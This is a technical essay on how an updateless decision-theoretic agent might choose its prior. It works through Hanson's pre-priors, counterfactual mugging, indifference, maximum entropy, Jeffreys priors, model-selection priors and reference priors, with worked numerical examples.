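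Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, proposed a more definite test, which some coherent priors fail. It asks whether your prior fits your beliefs about how you came to have it. Hanson imagines an earlier standpoint from which you don't yet know which priors you and other people will receive. Your beliefs from that standpoint are your *pre-prior*, q. If p₁, …, p_N are the priors that nature hands out and yours is pᵢ, Hanson requires that

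$$q(E\mid p_1,\dots,p_N)=p_i(E)$$

for every event E. In other words, your prior should be what you would get by conditioning your pre-prior on the fact that everyone received the priors they did.

Suppose a gene sets your prior probability of a good harvest at 0.8 if you inherit the optimistic version and 0.4 if you inherit the pessimistic one, and you had an equal chance of inheriting either. If you accept the usual account of inheritance, which version you got has nothing to do with the harvest, so your pre-prior must give a good harvest the same probability in both cases. Hanson's condition requires that probability to be 0.8 in one case and 0.4 in the other. You therefore can't meet the condition if you accept that account of inheritance and let the gene set your prior.

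Hanson applies the same reasoning to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute the disagreement to different priors. Each must believe that their own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where one was more likely, and that the other's prior tracks the truth only to the extent that it varies with their own. Genes and upbringing don't seem to give either astronomer's prior this advantage. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

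Demski's *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* recommends considering the argument carefully but calls it "not clearly right". Even if the argument is right, it doesn't single out one prior, because Hanson allows people to have different pre-priors.

Hanson's condition also conditions on the agent's origin, which is the kind of updating an updateless agent refuses to do. Suppose Omega tosses its coin before the agent exists, and the agent's makers build the result into its prior. After tails, the agent starts out certain of tails. This satisfies Hanson's condition, because the pre-prior conditioned on the agent having such a prior also gives tails a probability of 1. The agent then refuses to pay, although the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 under the pre-prior. So a prior can satisfy Hanson's condition and still contain the information that makes the agent refuse.

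### The prior as a measure of care

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considered four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean. If only one world is real, the weights could be beliefs about which one it is. If some worlds are more real than others, the weights could measure how real each one is. If all of them are real, the weights could be either beliefs about which one you are in or measures of how much you care about each. Every option seemed to make the weights arbitrary, and Dai leaned towards care because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

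The mathematics of policy choice permits this reading. An updateless agent ranks policies by

$$V(\delta)=\sum_w \pi(w)\,u(w,\delta),$$

where π(w) is the prior weight of world w and u(w, δ) is the utility of following policy δ there. Choose any positive number c(w) for each world, as long as K = Σ c(w)π(w) is finite. Now multiply each prior weight by c(w), divide by K so that the weights still add up to 1, and divide the utilities in each world by c(w):

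$$\pi'(w)=\frac{c(w)\,\pi(w)}{K},\qquad u'(w,\delta)=\frac{u(w,\delta)}{c(w)}.$$

The factors c(w) cancel, so the value of each policy δ becomes V(δ)/K. Dividing all the values by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the agent chooses the same policy as before. Its choices depend only on the products π(w)u(w, δ).

Counterfactual mugging is easy to check because it has two worlds. Agent A thinks the coin is fair and values a dollar equally in both worlds. Agent B thinks the probability of heads is 0.5%, but values a dollar 199 times as much in the heads world as in the tails world.

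| | Prior for heads | Value of $1 after heads | Prior for tails | Value of $1 after tails | Expected utility of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 4,950 |
| Agent B | 0.005 | 199 | 0.995 | 1 | 9,850.5 |

In both worlds, the product of prior and value is 1.99 times as large for B as for A. B therefore values every policy at 1.99 times what A does, and both pay. The earlier agent with a 0.5% prior refused because it valued dollars equally in the two worlds. A and B would make the same choices on any bets with dollar payoffs in these worlds, so you could not tell from those choices which of them thought the coin was fair.

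The same exchange works for an updateful agent, because conditioning multiplies the old and new weights by the same likelihoods. But it matters less as the agent learns. Once the evidence rules out every world but one, how much the agent cared about the others no longer makes a difference. An updateless agent keeps comparing worlds by these products, however much it learns.

To separate belief from care, you would need a prize that is worth the same in every world. Statisticians usually assume they have one, for example by treating a minute late for class as equally bad whatever the traffic. Matolcsi looked for such a prize and didn't find one that always works. Money doesn't work because ten dollars buys very little during hyperinflation.

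Chocolate works better as the prize, except in cases with repeated experiences. Suppose someone will wake once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and will forget each waking. At each waking, they choose between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. If eating and forgetting two chocolates is twice as good as eating one, the options are equally good at p = 1/3. If two are no better than one, the options are equally good at about p = 0.38. So the "probability" of heads depends on how much you value a repeated experience. Matolcsi last tried a happy planet appearing far away as the prize, which works for questions about rain or inflation. But if the question is whether you live in a simulation, it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside it.

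A commenter on Dai's post asked why, if nothing makes one set of weights correct, you shouldn't care only about worlds where everything goes the way you want. Dai answered that you presumably don't have those values, and that you don't swap your values for more convenient ones, just as you wouldn't change your utility function to make everything infinitely good. Dai also asked whether someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would put all their money into lottery tickets. If they wouldn't, they may already care more about simple, orderly worlds.

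Daniel Kokotajlo raised an objection that is harder to answer, in the comments under Benya (2014), *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. It was directed at the view that all mathematically possible worlds exist equally and that simple ones merely matter more to us. Kokotajlo argued that you can make any theory fit ordinary behaviour by adjusting your values. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter could say that, in a big enough universe, some copies of them live in solar systems with such a teapot, and that those copies matter most. Scott Garrabrant, who defended the view, conceded that nothing objective separates the two cases. This seems a serious problem for the view. Any prior can be exchanged for a change in the utility function, so the fact that the weights can be read as measures of care is no evidence that this reading is correct.

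### What is left of the uninformative prior

On the subjective view, an uninformative prior is right only for an agent that has no opinion. Requiring one makes most sense on the objective view, where the prior is meant to represent ignorance. Dai doubts that any prior can represent total ignorance, because anyone could infer something from the weights it assigns. Evolution might have built useful information into our priors, but Dai replies that we can trust this only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, in which case evolution would also have needed a prior to start from.

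If the weights measure care, calling a prior flat tells you very little. With finitely many worlds, you can make any prior that excludes none of them flat by moving the differences in weight into the utilities, which is how agent B becomes agent A. A flat prior has a definite meaning only after something else has fixed how to compare utilities between worlds. The remaining case for a flat prior is a moral demand for impartiality, that no world should count for more than another without a reason.

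Even people who accept that demand disagree about what it requires. Garrabrant wanted to count all worlds equally, but equal weights are impossible when there are infinitely many worlds, and the closest alternative seemed to be a measure that favours simple ones. Benya also cares more about simple worlds, but the difference is smaller than such a measure requires. For example, a world where everyone on Earth once hears a voice from nowhere announce a truth about the universe takes much longer to describe than the same world without that event. The measure would therefore give it far less weight, but Benya cares about it almost as much.

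Matolcsi goes further in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, giving simplicity only about 0.1% of the initial weight and spreading the rest over worlds that are dramatic, beautiful or good in other ways. Matolcsi argues that choosing a purely mathematical prior is "cheating", because simplicity appeals to us only after we have seen how well simple physical laws work. Matolcsi still acts almost entirely for the sake of simple worlds, since someone who sees an orderly world has little idea how to affect the others. By a rough estimate, the other worlds account for about 1% of the effect Matolcsi's decisions have on what Matolcsi values.

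Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of learning agents, accepts that there is no unique correct prior. In the comments under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai had said that "subjective/arbitrary" would be a "pretty unsatisfying" answer to how an agent should choose its prior. Kosoy replied that the choice is subjective but not unlimited. Two priors μ and ν count as equivalent if, for some constant C,

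$$\mu\le C\nu\quad\text{and}\quad \nu\le C\mu,$$

so that neither ever gives anything more than C times the probability that the other does. Kosoy expects there to be a right class of equivalent priors, but no right member of it.

No prior is best in every universe, according to a no-free-lunch argument. An agent tends to do better in environments to which its prior gives more weight, so agents with different priors flourish in different universes. To call one prior better on average, you would already need weights for the universes. For AI, Kosoy suggests having the system learn the user's prior. The system would need another prior to do this, which its designers could base on a natural measure of how long a hypothesis takes to describe. Kosoy expects the reasonable choices to give similar results.

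The no-free-lunch argument seems sound, and it explains why no prior wins everywhere. But a bounded factor between priors matters much less to an agent that learns than to one that doesn't. Evidence that favours the truth by much more than C to 1 will overwhelm the difference between two equivalent priors. The priors that gave heads 2% and 0.5% are equivalent with C = 4, yet they commit an updateless agent to opposite policies towards Omega.

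## Priors from symmetry, maximum entropy and Jeffreys's rule

The agents that gave heads 2% and 0.5% started from opinions. Default priors are an attempt to do without opinions, and the oldest of them gives alternatives equal probabilities if you know of no reason to favour one over another. Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on this idea two centuries ago, and John Maynard Keynes, who criticized it, named it the *principle of indifference*. For example, if a prize is behind one of three doors, hardly anyone objects to giving each door a probability of 1/3.

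The principle of indifference is hard to state precisely. Standard mathematical probability has no rigorous version of it, as *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out, so the mathematics alone can't separate good uses from bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* also finds it unclear what being "equally uncertain" about several cases could mean beyond giving them equal probabilities.

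### The cube factory

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side below half a foot. If all side lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. But a side below half a foot means a face below a quarter of a square foot and a volume below an eighth of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if all areas are equally likely and 1/8 if all volumes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example, adapted from Bas van Fraassen, to show that indifference can give one event several probabilities.

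Suppose a ticket costs $0.30 and pays $1 if the side is below half a foot.

| Probability spread evenly over | Chance that the side is below 1/2 | Expected gain from the ticket | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 1/2 | +$0.20 | Buy |
| Face area | 1/4 | −$0.05 | Refuse |
| Volume | 1/8 | −$0.175 | Refuse |

An agent with a uniform prior on the k-th power of the side gives the event probability 2⁻ᵏ. This probability can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on the positive number k. The agent buys the ticket if k is below about 1.74.

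If the factory keeps selling tickets on new cubes, the data will wash out the choice of description, provided the agent's prior covers many possible production processes. But Omega can offer the same gamble after the fact. It measures a single cube. If the side is above half a foot, it asks the agent for 30 cents. If the side is below half a foot, it gives the agent 70 cents, provided it predicts that the agent would have paid in the other case. With prior probability p for a small cube, the policy of paying is worth

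$$0.70\,p-0.30\,(1-p)=p-0.30,$$

which is exactly the value of the ticket. Now let the cube be a large one. An updateless agent that was indifferent over sides still pays, and one that was indifferent over volumes refuses.

Finite lists of cases have the same problem. *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that the cases on the list may be the wrong ones to treat equally. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats an example of Glenn Shafer's. If the cases are life or no life around the star Sirius, treating them equally gives life a probability of 1/2, but if they are life, planets without life, and no planets, it gives life 1/3.

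Kass and Wasserman don't think this matters much in practice, because a scientist can judge which level of detail is meaningful, and in a decision problem the decision may determine the level. That seems reasonable for a statistician with one decision to make. But an agent choosing a policy for its whole future would need one list of cases that works for every decision it might face, including, say, the types of predictor it might meet.

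The choice of which cases to treat as equally probable can even determine whether the agent learns anything. Suppose the agent will make 1,000 yes-or-no observations, an example based on one in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). It could give the same probability to each possible number of yeses, from 0 to 1,000, or to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Indifference over sequences makes the agent about 95% sure in advance that the number of yeses will be between 469 and 531. It also makes the observations independent, so after 999 yeses in a row the agent would still give a yes on the last observation a probability of 1/2. With indifference over counts, that probability would be 1000/1001.

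The philosopher Rudolf Carnap favoured a prior that treats all possible counts as equally likely, partly because it allows learning from experience. Infinitely many other priors also allow this, so wanting to learn isn't enough to determine which prior to use.

### Maximum entropy

Indifference is no help to someone who knows a little. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, proposed choosing the distribution that is as spread out as possible while still agreeing with what you know. The measure of spread is *entropy*:

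$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

If you know nothing beyond a finite list of cases, entropy is highest when they all have the same probability, so the maximum entropy rule includes the principle of indifference as a special case.

Jaynes's best-known example is a die whose average score is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. You want the six probabilities that maximise H, subject to adding up to 1 and having a mean of 4.5. Attach a multiplier λ to the mean and μ to the total, and set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

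$$-\log p_i-1+\lambda i+\mu=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\lambda i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{6}e^{\lambda j}}.$$

The mean is 4.5 when λ is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as likely as the one before it.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

A die that lands 4 half the time and 5 half the time also averages 4.5. Jaynes justified choosing the distribution in the table instead by counting sequences of throws. Among long sequences with the required average, far more have roughly the frequencies in the table than have any other set of frequencies. With 100 throws, they outnumber the sequences of fifty 4s and fifty 5s by more than 10³⁰ to 1. This is a good argument if every sequence deserves equal weight, but that assumption is indifference again, applied to sequences.

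The argument also leads to the same failure to learn. Jaynes showed that if you fix only the expected number of successes in a series of trials, maximum entropy makes the trials independent. He saw this as a merit because the rule doesn't assume correlations that weren't given. But an agent that knew only the average and applied the rule to a series of throws would still give the next throw a 0.347 probability of being a six after a thousand sixes in a row.

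Maximum entropy can also clash with Bayes's rule, as in an example from Teddy Seidenfeld that Kass and Wasserman retell. Suppose you know that a die's expected score is 3.5. Maximum entropy then gives each face a probability of 1/6. You then learn that the die has landed on an odd number. Conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, but maximising entropy again, with both "odd" and the mean of 3.5 as constraints, gives them 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47. An updateless agent can avoid the clash by maximising entropy only once, at the start. It still has to decide which parts of its knowledge to treat as constraints and which as observations, and its policy will depend on that choice.

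To learn about the die, the agent needs a prior over the ways the die could be biased, and those form a continuous range. Entropy for a continuous quantity requires a *base measure* m, which fixes what counts as evenly spread:

$$H=-\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

With no constraints, the maximum is at p = m, with m rescaled to total 1, so the base measure is already a prior for someone who knows nothing. In the cube factory, a base measure flat over sides gives a probability of 1/2 and one flat over volumes gives 1/8, and the agent buys or refuses the ticket as before.

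Jaynes admitted this and tried to fix the base measure by symmetry. The prior should stay the same under any change of units that leaves the problem the same. For a positive quantity x with no natural unit, this leads to a weight proportional to 1/x. The weight has the same form for lengths, areas and volumes, so it seemed to solve the cube factory problem, but its total is infinite. You can make the total finite by ignoring cubes with sides below a hundredth of a foot. The chance of a side below half a foot is then about 0.85, but it moves towards 1 as you lower the cut-off.

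### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Harold Jeffreys published a more general rule whose result doesn't depend on how anyone labels the parameter. It starts from the likelihood p(x|θ). The slope of log p(x|θ) shows how strongly an observation x favours a slightly higher or lower θ. The average of the squared slope is the *Fisher information*:

$$I(\theta)=E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(x\mid\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

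The Fisher information I(θ) is large where a small change in θ would noticeably change the distribution of the data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to its square root, √I(θ). With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix, and the prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant.

To see that relabelling makes no difference, let φ be another label for the same parameter, such as the volume of a cube instead of its side. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

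$$I(\varphi)=I(\theta)\left(\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{I(\varphi)}=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|.$$

Multiplying by the factor |dθ/dφ| also converts a density over θ into a density over φ. You therefore get the same prior whether you apply the rule to θ and convert the result, or apply it to φ directly. A flat prior over θ usually doesn't stay flat when converted, because |dθ/dφ| usually isn't constant. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (Mana, 2016) gives the version for several parameters, in which the determinant gains the corresponding factor.

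For a coin with chance of heads θ, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

$$\log p(x\mid\theta)=x\log\theta+(1-x)\log(1-\theta),$$

and its slope is (x − θ)/[θ(1 − θ)]. The average of (x − θ)² is θ(1 − θ), so

$$I(\theta)=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)},\qquad \pi(\theta)\propto\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

This is the Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution, which is worth half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail. (Tossing the coin n times multiplies the information by n, which cancels when you rescale the prior.)

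The Jeffreys prior puts about 41% of its probability on coins that land the same way more than 90% of the time, compared with 20% under the flat prior, Beta(1,1). Both priors give the first toss a 1/2 chance of heads, but the chance that the first two tosses both land heads is 3/8 under the Jeffreys prior and 1/3 under the flat one. A ticket that costs $0.35 and pays $1 for two heads is worth buying under the Jeffreys prior but not under the flat one. Jeffreys's rule improves on indifference because the agent's choice doesn't depend on how the coin's bias is parameterised, but this is no evidence that 3/8 is the right probability.

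### What the rule still needs

Jeffreys's rule can't be applied to the cube factory until someone says how the cubes produce data. Suppose the agent expects to measure a cube with a ruler, and the errors follow the same bell curve at every length. The Fisher information is then constant over sides, so the prior is flat over sides and the agent buys the 30-cent ticket. If it expects to measure the volume in a tank of water, with the same bell curve of errors at every volume, its prior is flat over volumes and it refuses. The arbitrary choice of description has become a choice of instrument. (The prior can also depend on the plan for when to stop collecting data.)

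Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, has an example in which the prior depends on which data arrive first. Two quantities each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and their correlation ρ is unknown. Their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, are independent and have variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. A statistician who receives the sums first and applies Jeffreys's rule to them gets a prior proportional to 1/(1 + ρ). One who receives the differences first gets 1/(1 − ρ). Someone who applies the rule to both sets together gets

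$$\pi(\rho)\propto\frac{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}{1-\rho^2}.$$

A statistician who starts from the sums gives a correlation of −0.8 nine times the prior weight of +0.8, and one who starts from the differences reverses that ratio. If both then update on all the data, they still disagree, because they multiply different priors by the same likelihood.

An updateless agent could try to avoid this by applying the rule to a joint model of everything it might ever observe. But to write that model down, it would first have to decide what the world might be like, which is already a large part of choosing a prior. Liu thinks the rule solves the formal problem of which density to use if a density can represent ignorance and must stay consistent under a change of coordinates. The rule doesn't establish that a density can represent ignorance.

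The rule can also go badly wrong with many parameters. Jeffreys noticed this for measurements with an unknown mean μ and an unknown spread σ, where his general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². If there are k groups of measurements with separate means and a common spread, each extra mean adds a factor of 1/σ, and the prior becomes proportional to 1/σᵏ⁺¹. With ten means, doubling σ divides the prior weight by 2,048. Kass and Wasserman note that, for the same 30 measurements and the same estimated spread, the rule leaves you at least as certain about one mean when estimating ten as when estimating only that one.

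Jeffreys found this unacceptable and used his judgement to overrule his own rule in one of the most familiar problems in statistics. He recommended treating the means separately from the spread, which leads to 1/σ however many means there are. Mana shows that for a single mean this also restores the usual correction for having estimated the mean from the same data.

Kass and Wasserman conclude that trusting any default prior is dangerous when there are few data for each parameter, but that Jeffreys's rule and its variants are reasonable when there are plenty. The second conclusion is of little help to an updateless agent facing Omega, since no amount of data will correct its prior in that case.

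Jeffreys came to think that a default prior didn't have to be the only logically correct one. In 1955 he wrote that if several rules turned out equally good, scientists could choose between them by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. That works well when the data will soon outweigh the prior, but two updateless agents with different conventions might treat Omega differently forever.

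### Eight default priors over models

Statisticians are still looking for an agreed convention for default priors. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) compares eight default priors for deciding which of k candidate variables belong in a statistical model. Each variable is either in or out, so there are 2ᵏ models. Each prior gives the same probability to models with the same number of variables.

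Giving every model the same prior probability was once routine. If a million genes might affect a disease, this uniform prior implies a probability of about 95% that between 499,000 and 501,000 of them do. Jeffreys suggested a different prior for this problem. With k candidate variables, it gives each possible *number* of variables in the model the same probability, 1/(k + 1), and divides that equally among the models of that size. It doesn't come from Fisher information. In a study of 4,088 genes, this prior gave one gene a posterior probability of 0.97 and 97% of the genes less than 0.005, while the uniform prior left most of them near 0.5.

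Berger and colleagues checked the priors against these requirements:

- With a single candidate variable, the models with and without it should each get 1/2.
- The formula should be simple.
- Under *weak parsimony*, the total probability of all models of a given size should never rise with size. Under *strong parsimony*, the same should hold for the probability of a single model.
- Under *multiplicity control*, medium-sized models shouldn't dominate just because there are so many of them. A stricter version asks for the same degree of control as Jeffreys's prior, with the total for medium-sized models shrinking in proportion to 1/k.
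- Under *hard objectivity*, each variable should have a prior probability of 1/2 of being in the model. *Soft objectivity* only requires that this probability doesn't shrink to zero as k grows.

They also tried all eight on data about obesity in 591 children, with 47 candidate variables. The last column gives the number of variables in the most probable model.

| Prior | How it spreads probability | Requirements it fails | Variables |
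|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equally over models | Weak parsimony, both versions of multiplicity control | 15 |
| Jeffreys | Equally over sizes | Strong parsimony | 47 |
| Harmonic | Size d in proportion to 1/(1 + d) | Single variable, strong parsimony, Jeffreys's degree of control, both kinds of objectivity | 47 |
| Casella-Moreno-Girón | Sizes follow a mixture of Poisson distributions | All except weak parsimony and basic multiplicity control | 8 |
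| Half-k | Like Jeffreys up to about k/2 variables, then equally over larger models | Simplicity, hard objectivity | 12 |
| Half-p | Chance of inclusion is uniform from 0 to about 1/2 | Hard objectivity | 12 |
| Beta(1,2) | Chance of inclusion follows Beta(1,2) | Single variable, strong parsimony, hard objectivity | 12 |
| Hierarchical | Chance of inclusion follows Beta(1,α), with α uncertain | Single variable, simplicity, strong parsimony, hard objectivity | 12 |

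Under Jeffreys's prior, the most probable model was the one with all 47 variables, which Berger and colleagues regard as scientifically untenable. The prior gives each model size a probability of 1/48. The full model receives all of that probability because it is the only one of its size, while the 1/48 for 12-variable models is split among about 52 billion of them. The data corrected the priors on individual variables more effectively, so each variable's posterior probability of belonging in the model was much the same under most of the priors. The main exceptions were the uniform and Casella-Moreno-Girón priors.

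No prior of this kind can meet every requirement. Hard objectivity requires an expected model size of k/2. Under weak parsimony, a larger size is never more probable than a smaller one, so the expected size can reach k/2 only if all sizes are equally likely. That is Jeffreys's prior, which violates strong parsimony whenever there are at least two variables.

Berger and colleagues hoped to find one prior they could recommend generally, but they did not. They reject the uniform, Jeffreys and Casella-Moreno-Girón priors. They suggest Half-p for people who want strong parsimony and don't mind nearly excluding large models. For everyone else, they suggest the harmonic prior if they want each variable's chance of inclusion to fall as k grows, and Beta(1,2) or the hierarchical prior if they don't. In the obesity data, the harmonic prior made the 47-variable model the most probable.

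So even specialists in default priors have to ask how sparse the user wants the models to be, and the answer can change the weights a lot. With 47 variables, Jeffreys's prior gives the full model about 50 trillion times the probability that Half-p gives it. If something in a world where the full model is true depended on an updateless agent's policy, the stakes there would have to be about 50 trillion times higher under Half-p to count for as much as under Jeffreys's prior.

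## Reference priors, which leave the most to be learned

Jeffreys's rule requires specifying an experiment first. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed a method that deliberately starts from the experiment. Because a prior that leaves a lot to learn can't have assumed much, the method chooses the one under which you would expect to learn the most from repeating the experiment many times. Statisticians call this a *reference prior*.

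### How much an experiment should teach you

Bernardo used a measure that Dennis Lindley had published in 1956. Suppose you have a prior π(θ) and are about to observe x. Each possible x would give you a different posterior. To measure how far a posterior is from the prior, take the logarithm of the ratio between them and average it under the posterior. This average is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. Lindley's *expected information* averages the divergence again, over everything you might observe:

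$$G(\pi)=\sum_x p(x)\int \pi(\theta\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(\theta\mid x)}{\pi(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

With logarithms to base 2, information is measured in bits. You gain one bit when you learn the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers you thought equally likely.

Expected information doesn't depend on how you parametrize a continuous quantity, whereas entropy does. Klebanov, Sikorski and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework*, point out that using entropy also assumes you could measure θ directly and without error. You only see data that depend on θ, and G measures how much you can expect to learn from those data.

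G_k is the expected information from k repetitions. The table gives G_k, in bits, for k tosses of a coin under three priors. The first prior assigns probability 1/2 to the coin always landing heads and 1/2 to it always landing tails.

| Tosses | Always heads or always tails | Flat, Beta(1,1) | Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
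| 1,000 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

If you will toss the coin only once, you expect to learn the most under the first prior. But under that prior, you have nothing left to learn about the coin after one toss. Under the other two priors, once the number of tosses is large, doubling it adds about half a bit to what you expect to learn.

Bernardo was interested in the limit as k grows, when the data would determine θ exactly, and called it the *missing information*. This limit is infinite for most continuous parameters, so you can't choose a prior by maximizing it directly. You can still compare two priors by taking the difference between their totals at each k and letting k grow. For the coin, the Jeffreys prior's total exceeds the flat prior's by about 0.21 bits in the limit.

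### The formal definition

Bernardo's original account was largely informal. Berger, Bernardo and Sun made it precise for models with one continuous parameter in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors* (2009). They allow the prior π to be improper, but it must be positive and continuous and meet two further conditions.

*Permissibility* requires that the posteriors under π be proper whatever the data turn out to be. It also requires that posteriors from π restricted to a bounded range approximate them well when the range is large. Specifically, for some sequence of widening ranges, the divergence of the restricted posteriors from the full ones, averaged over the data, must shrink to zero. This excludes some of the infinite weightings that cause paradoxes.

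*Maximal missing information* is the condition that Berger and colleagues consider more important. Take any bounded range and any rival prior p, and rescale both priors to total 1 on that range, calling the results π₀ and p₀. Then

$$\lim_{k\to\infty}\big[G_k(\pi_0)-G_k(p_0)\big]\ge 0.$$

They also found a formula for the prior. Start with almost any convenient prior π*. For each θ, imagine k repetitions in which θ is the true value, and see how much density the posterior gives to θ. Average the logarithm of that density over the possible data:

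$$f_k(\theta)=\exp\Big\{E\big[\log\pi^*(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)\,\big|\,\theta\big]\Big\},\qquad \pi(\theta)=\lim_{k\to\infty}\frac{f_k(\theta)}{f_k(\theta_0)}.$$

Here θ₀ is any fixed value and only sets the scale. The reference prior therefore gives more weight to values that the experiment would determine more precisely.

The formula also shows where the Jeffreys prior comes from. In many familiar models, the posterior approaches a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(kI(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information. A narrower bell curve is taller, so the posterior's height is proportional to √I(θ), which is Jeffreys's rule. Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved that the two priors agree under conditions that essentially guarantee such a bell curve.

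The formula can work even when Jeffreys's rule fails, as it does for a triangular distribution between 0 and 1 with its peak at an unknown θ. The formal Fisher information is negative, so it has no real square root. Berger and colleagues used simulation to evaluate the formula at 13 values of θ, and the points lay almost exactly on Beta(1/2,1/2), the Jeffreys prior for a coin. They had only a heuristic argument that this was the exact answer, and a close fit doesn't guarantee that it is. In another of their examples, the function 1/(θ − 1) fitted nine simulated points nearly perfectly, but the exact formula turned out to be different.

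### Choosing which parameter matters

With several parameters, maximising the missing information about all of them together generally gives the Jeffreys prior, which has problems when there are many parameters. Bernardo recommended handling the parameters one at a time. You choose the quantity you want to learn about and treat the other parameters, which also affect the data, as *nuisance parameters*. With one nuisance parameter, you first find its reference prior for each fixed value of the quantity of interest. You use that prior to average the nuisance parameter out of the model, then find the reference prior for the quantity of interest in the model that remains. With more nuisance parameters, you have to put them in order.

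The result depends on what you want to know. Demortier, Jain and Prosper (2018), in *Reference priors for high energy physics*, give the example of measurements with unknown mean μ and spread σ. If you want to know μ, the reference prior is 1/σ. If you want to know the ratio μ/σ, it is

$$\pi(\theta,\sigma)\propto\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{1+\theta^2/2}},\qquad \theta=\mu/\sigma.$$

For any given σ, the prior for learning about μ gives a ratio of 10 the same weight as a ratio of 0. The prior for learning about the ratio gives 10 about a seventh of the weight it gives 0.

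A die makes the conflict easier to see. *Overall Objective Priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2015) gives the reference posterior for the chance of one outcome in an experiment with several. If that outcome occurs x times in n trials, the posterior is Beta(x + 1/2, n − x + 1/2). Before any trials this is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which has a mean of 1/2. The reference prior for learning the chance of any one face therefore gives that face a probability of 1/2 on the first throw. If you used a separate prior for each of the six faces, your probabilities would add up to 3 instead of 1.

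This hardly matters to a statistician with 600 throws. After 100 sixes, the posterior mean for a six is 100.5/601, or about 0.167. But an updateless agent that has to decide in advance how to respond to Omega's offers about the first throw would be using the 1/2. (The joint prior also depends on how you order the other five faces, which you can do in 120 ways.)

### One coin, two priors

The prior can change even when the quantity of interest doesn't. Suppose you want to know a coin's chance of heads, θ. If you plan to toss it n times, the reference prior is the Jeffreys prior for a coin:

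$$\pi(\theta)\propto\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

Now suppose you plan to keep tossing until you have r heads. If this takes N tosses, the log-likelihood is r log θ + (N − r) log(1 − θ), plus a term that doesn't involve θ. The average value of N is r/θ, so

$$I(\theta)=\frac{r}{\theta^2}+\frac{r/\theta-r}{(1-\theta)^2}=\frac{r}{\theta^2(1-\theta)},\qquad \pi(\theta)\propto\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}.$$

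The second prior gives more weight to coins that rarely land heads, because you would toss such a coin for longer and learn more. Only the stopping rule has changed. Sun and Berger (2008) say in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation* that the Jeffreys and reference priors typically depend on the stopping rule.

Suppose you get 3 heads in 12 tosses. The posterior mean is 0.269 if you had planned 12 tosses and 0.240 if you had planned to stop at the third head, even though the likelihood is proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under both plans. This difference violates the *likelihood principle*, which holds that two experiments with proportional likelihoods carry the same evidence about θ. The textbook section *The likelihood principle and reference priors* objects that the analysis depends on the experimenter's intentions. For an agent that updates, the difference soon becomes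 negligible. With 300 heads in 1,200 tosses, both means are 0.250.

The two priors can lead an updateless agent to choose differently before any tosses. The second prior is improper, so suppose the agent makes it proper by ignoring coins with less than a 1% chance of heads. The probability that the first toss lands heads is then about 0.33, compared with 0.50 under the first prior. Omega offers to toss the coin once. After tails it will ask for $40, and after heads it will pay $60 if the agent would have paid after tails. A policy of paying has an expected value of 100p − 40 dollars, where p is the prior probability of heads. The agent therefore commits to paying if it planned a fixed number of tosses, and to refusing if it planned to wait for a fixed number of heads.

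### An agent that chooses its own experiments

Three premises turn this into a serious problem for an updateless agent:

- The agent compares all its policies using a single prior.
- The policy it chooses determines which experiments it runs and when it stops.
- A reference prior has no definite form until someone specifies the experiment.

If all three are true, the agent needs a prior to choose its policy and needs the policy to find its prior.

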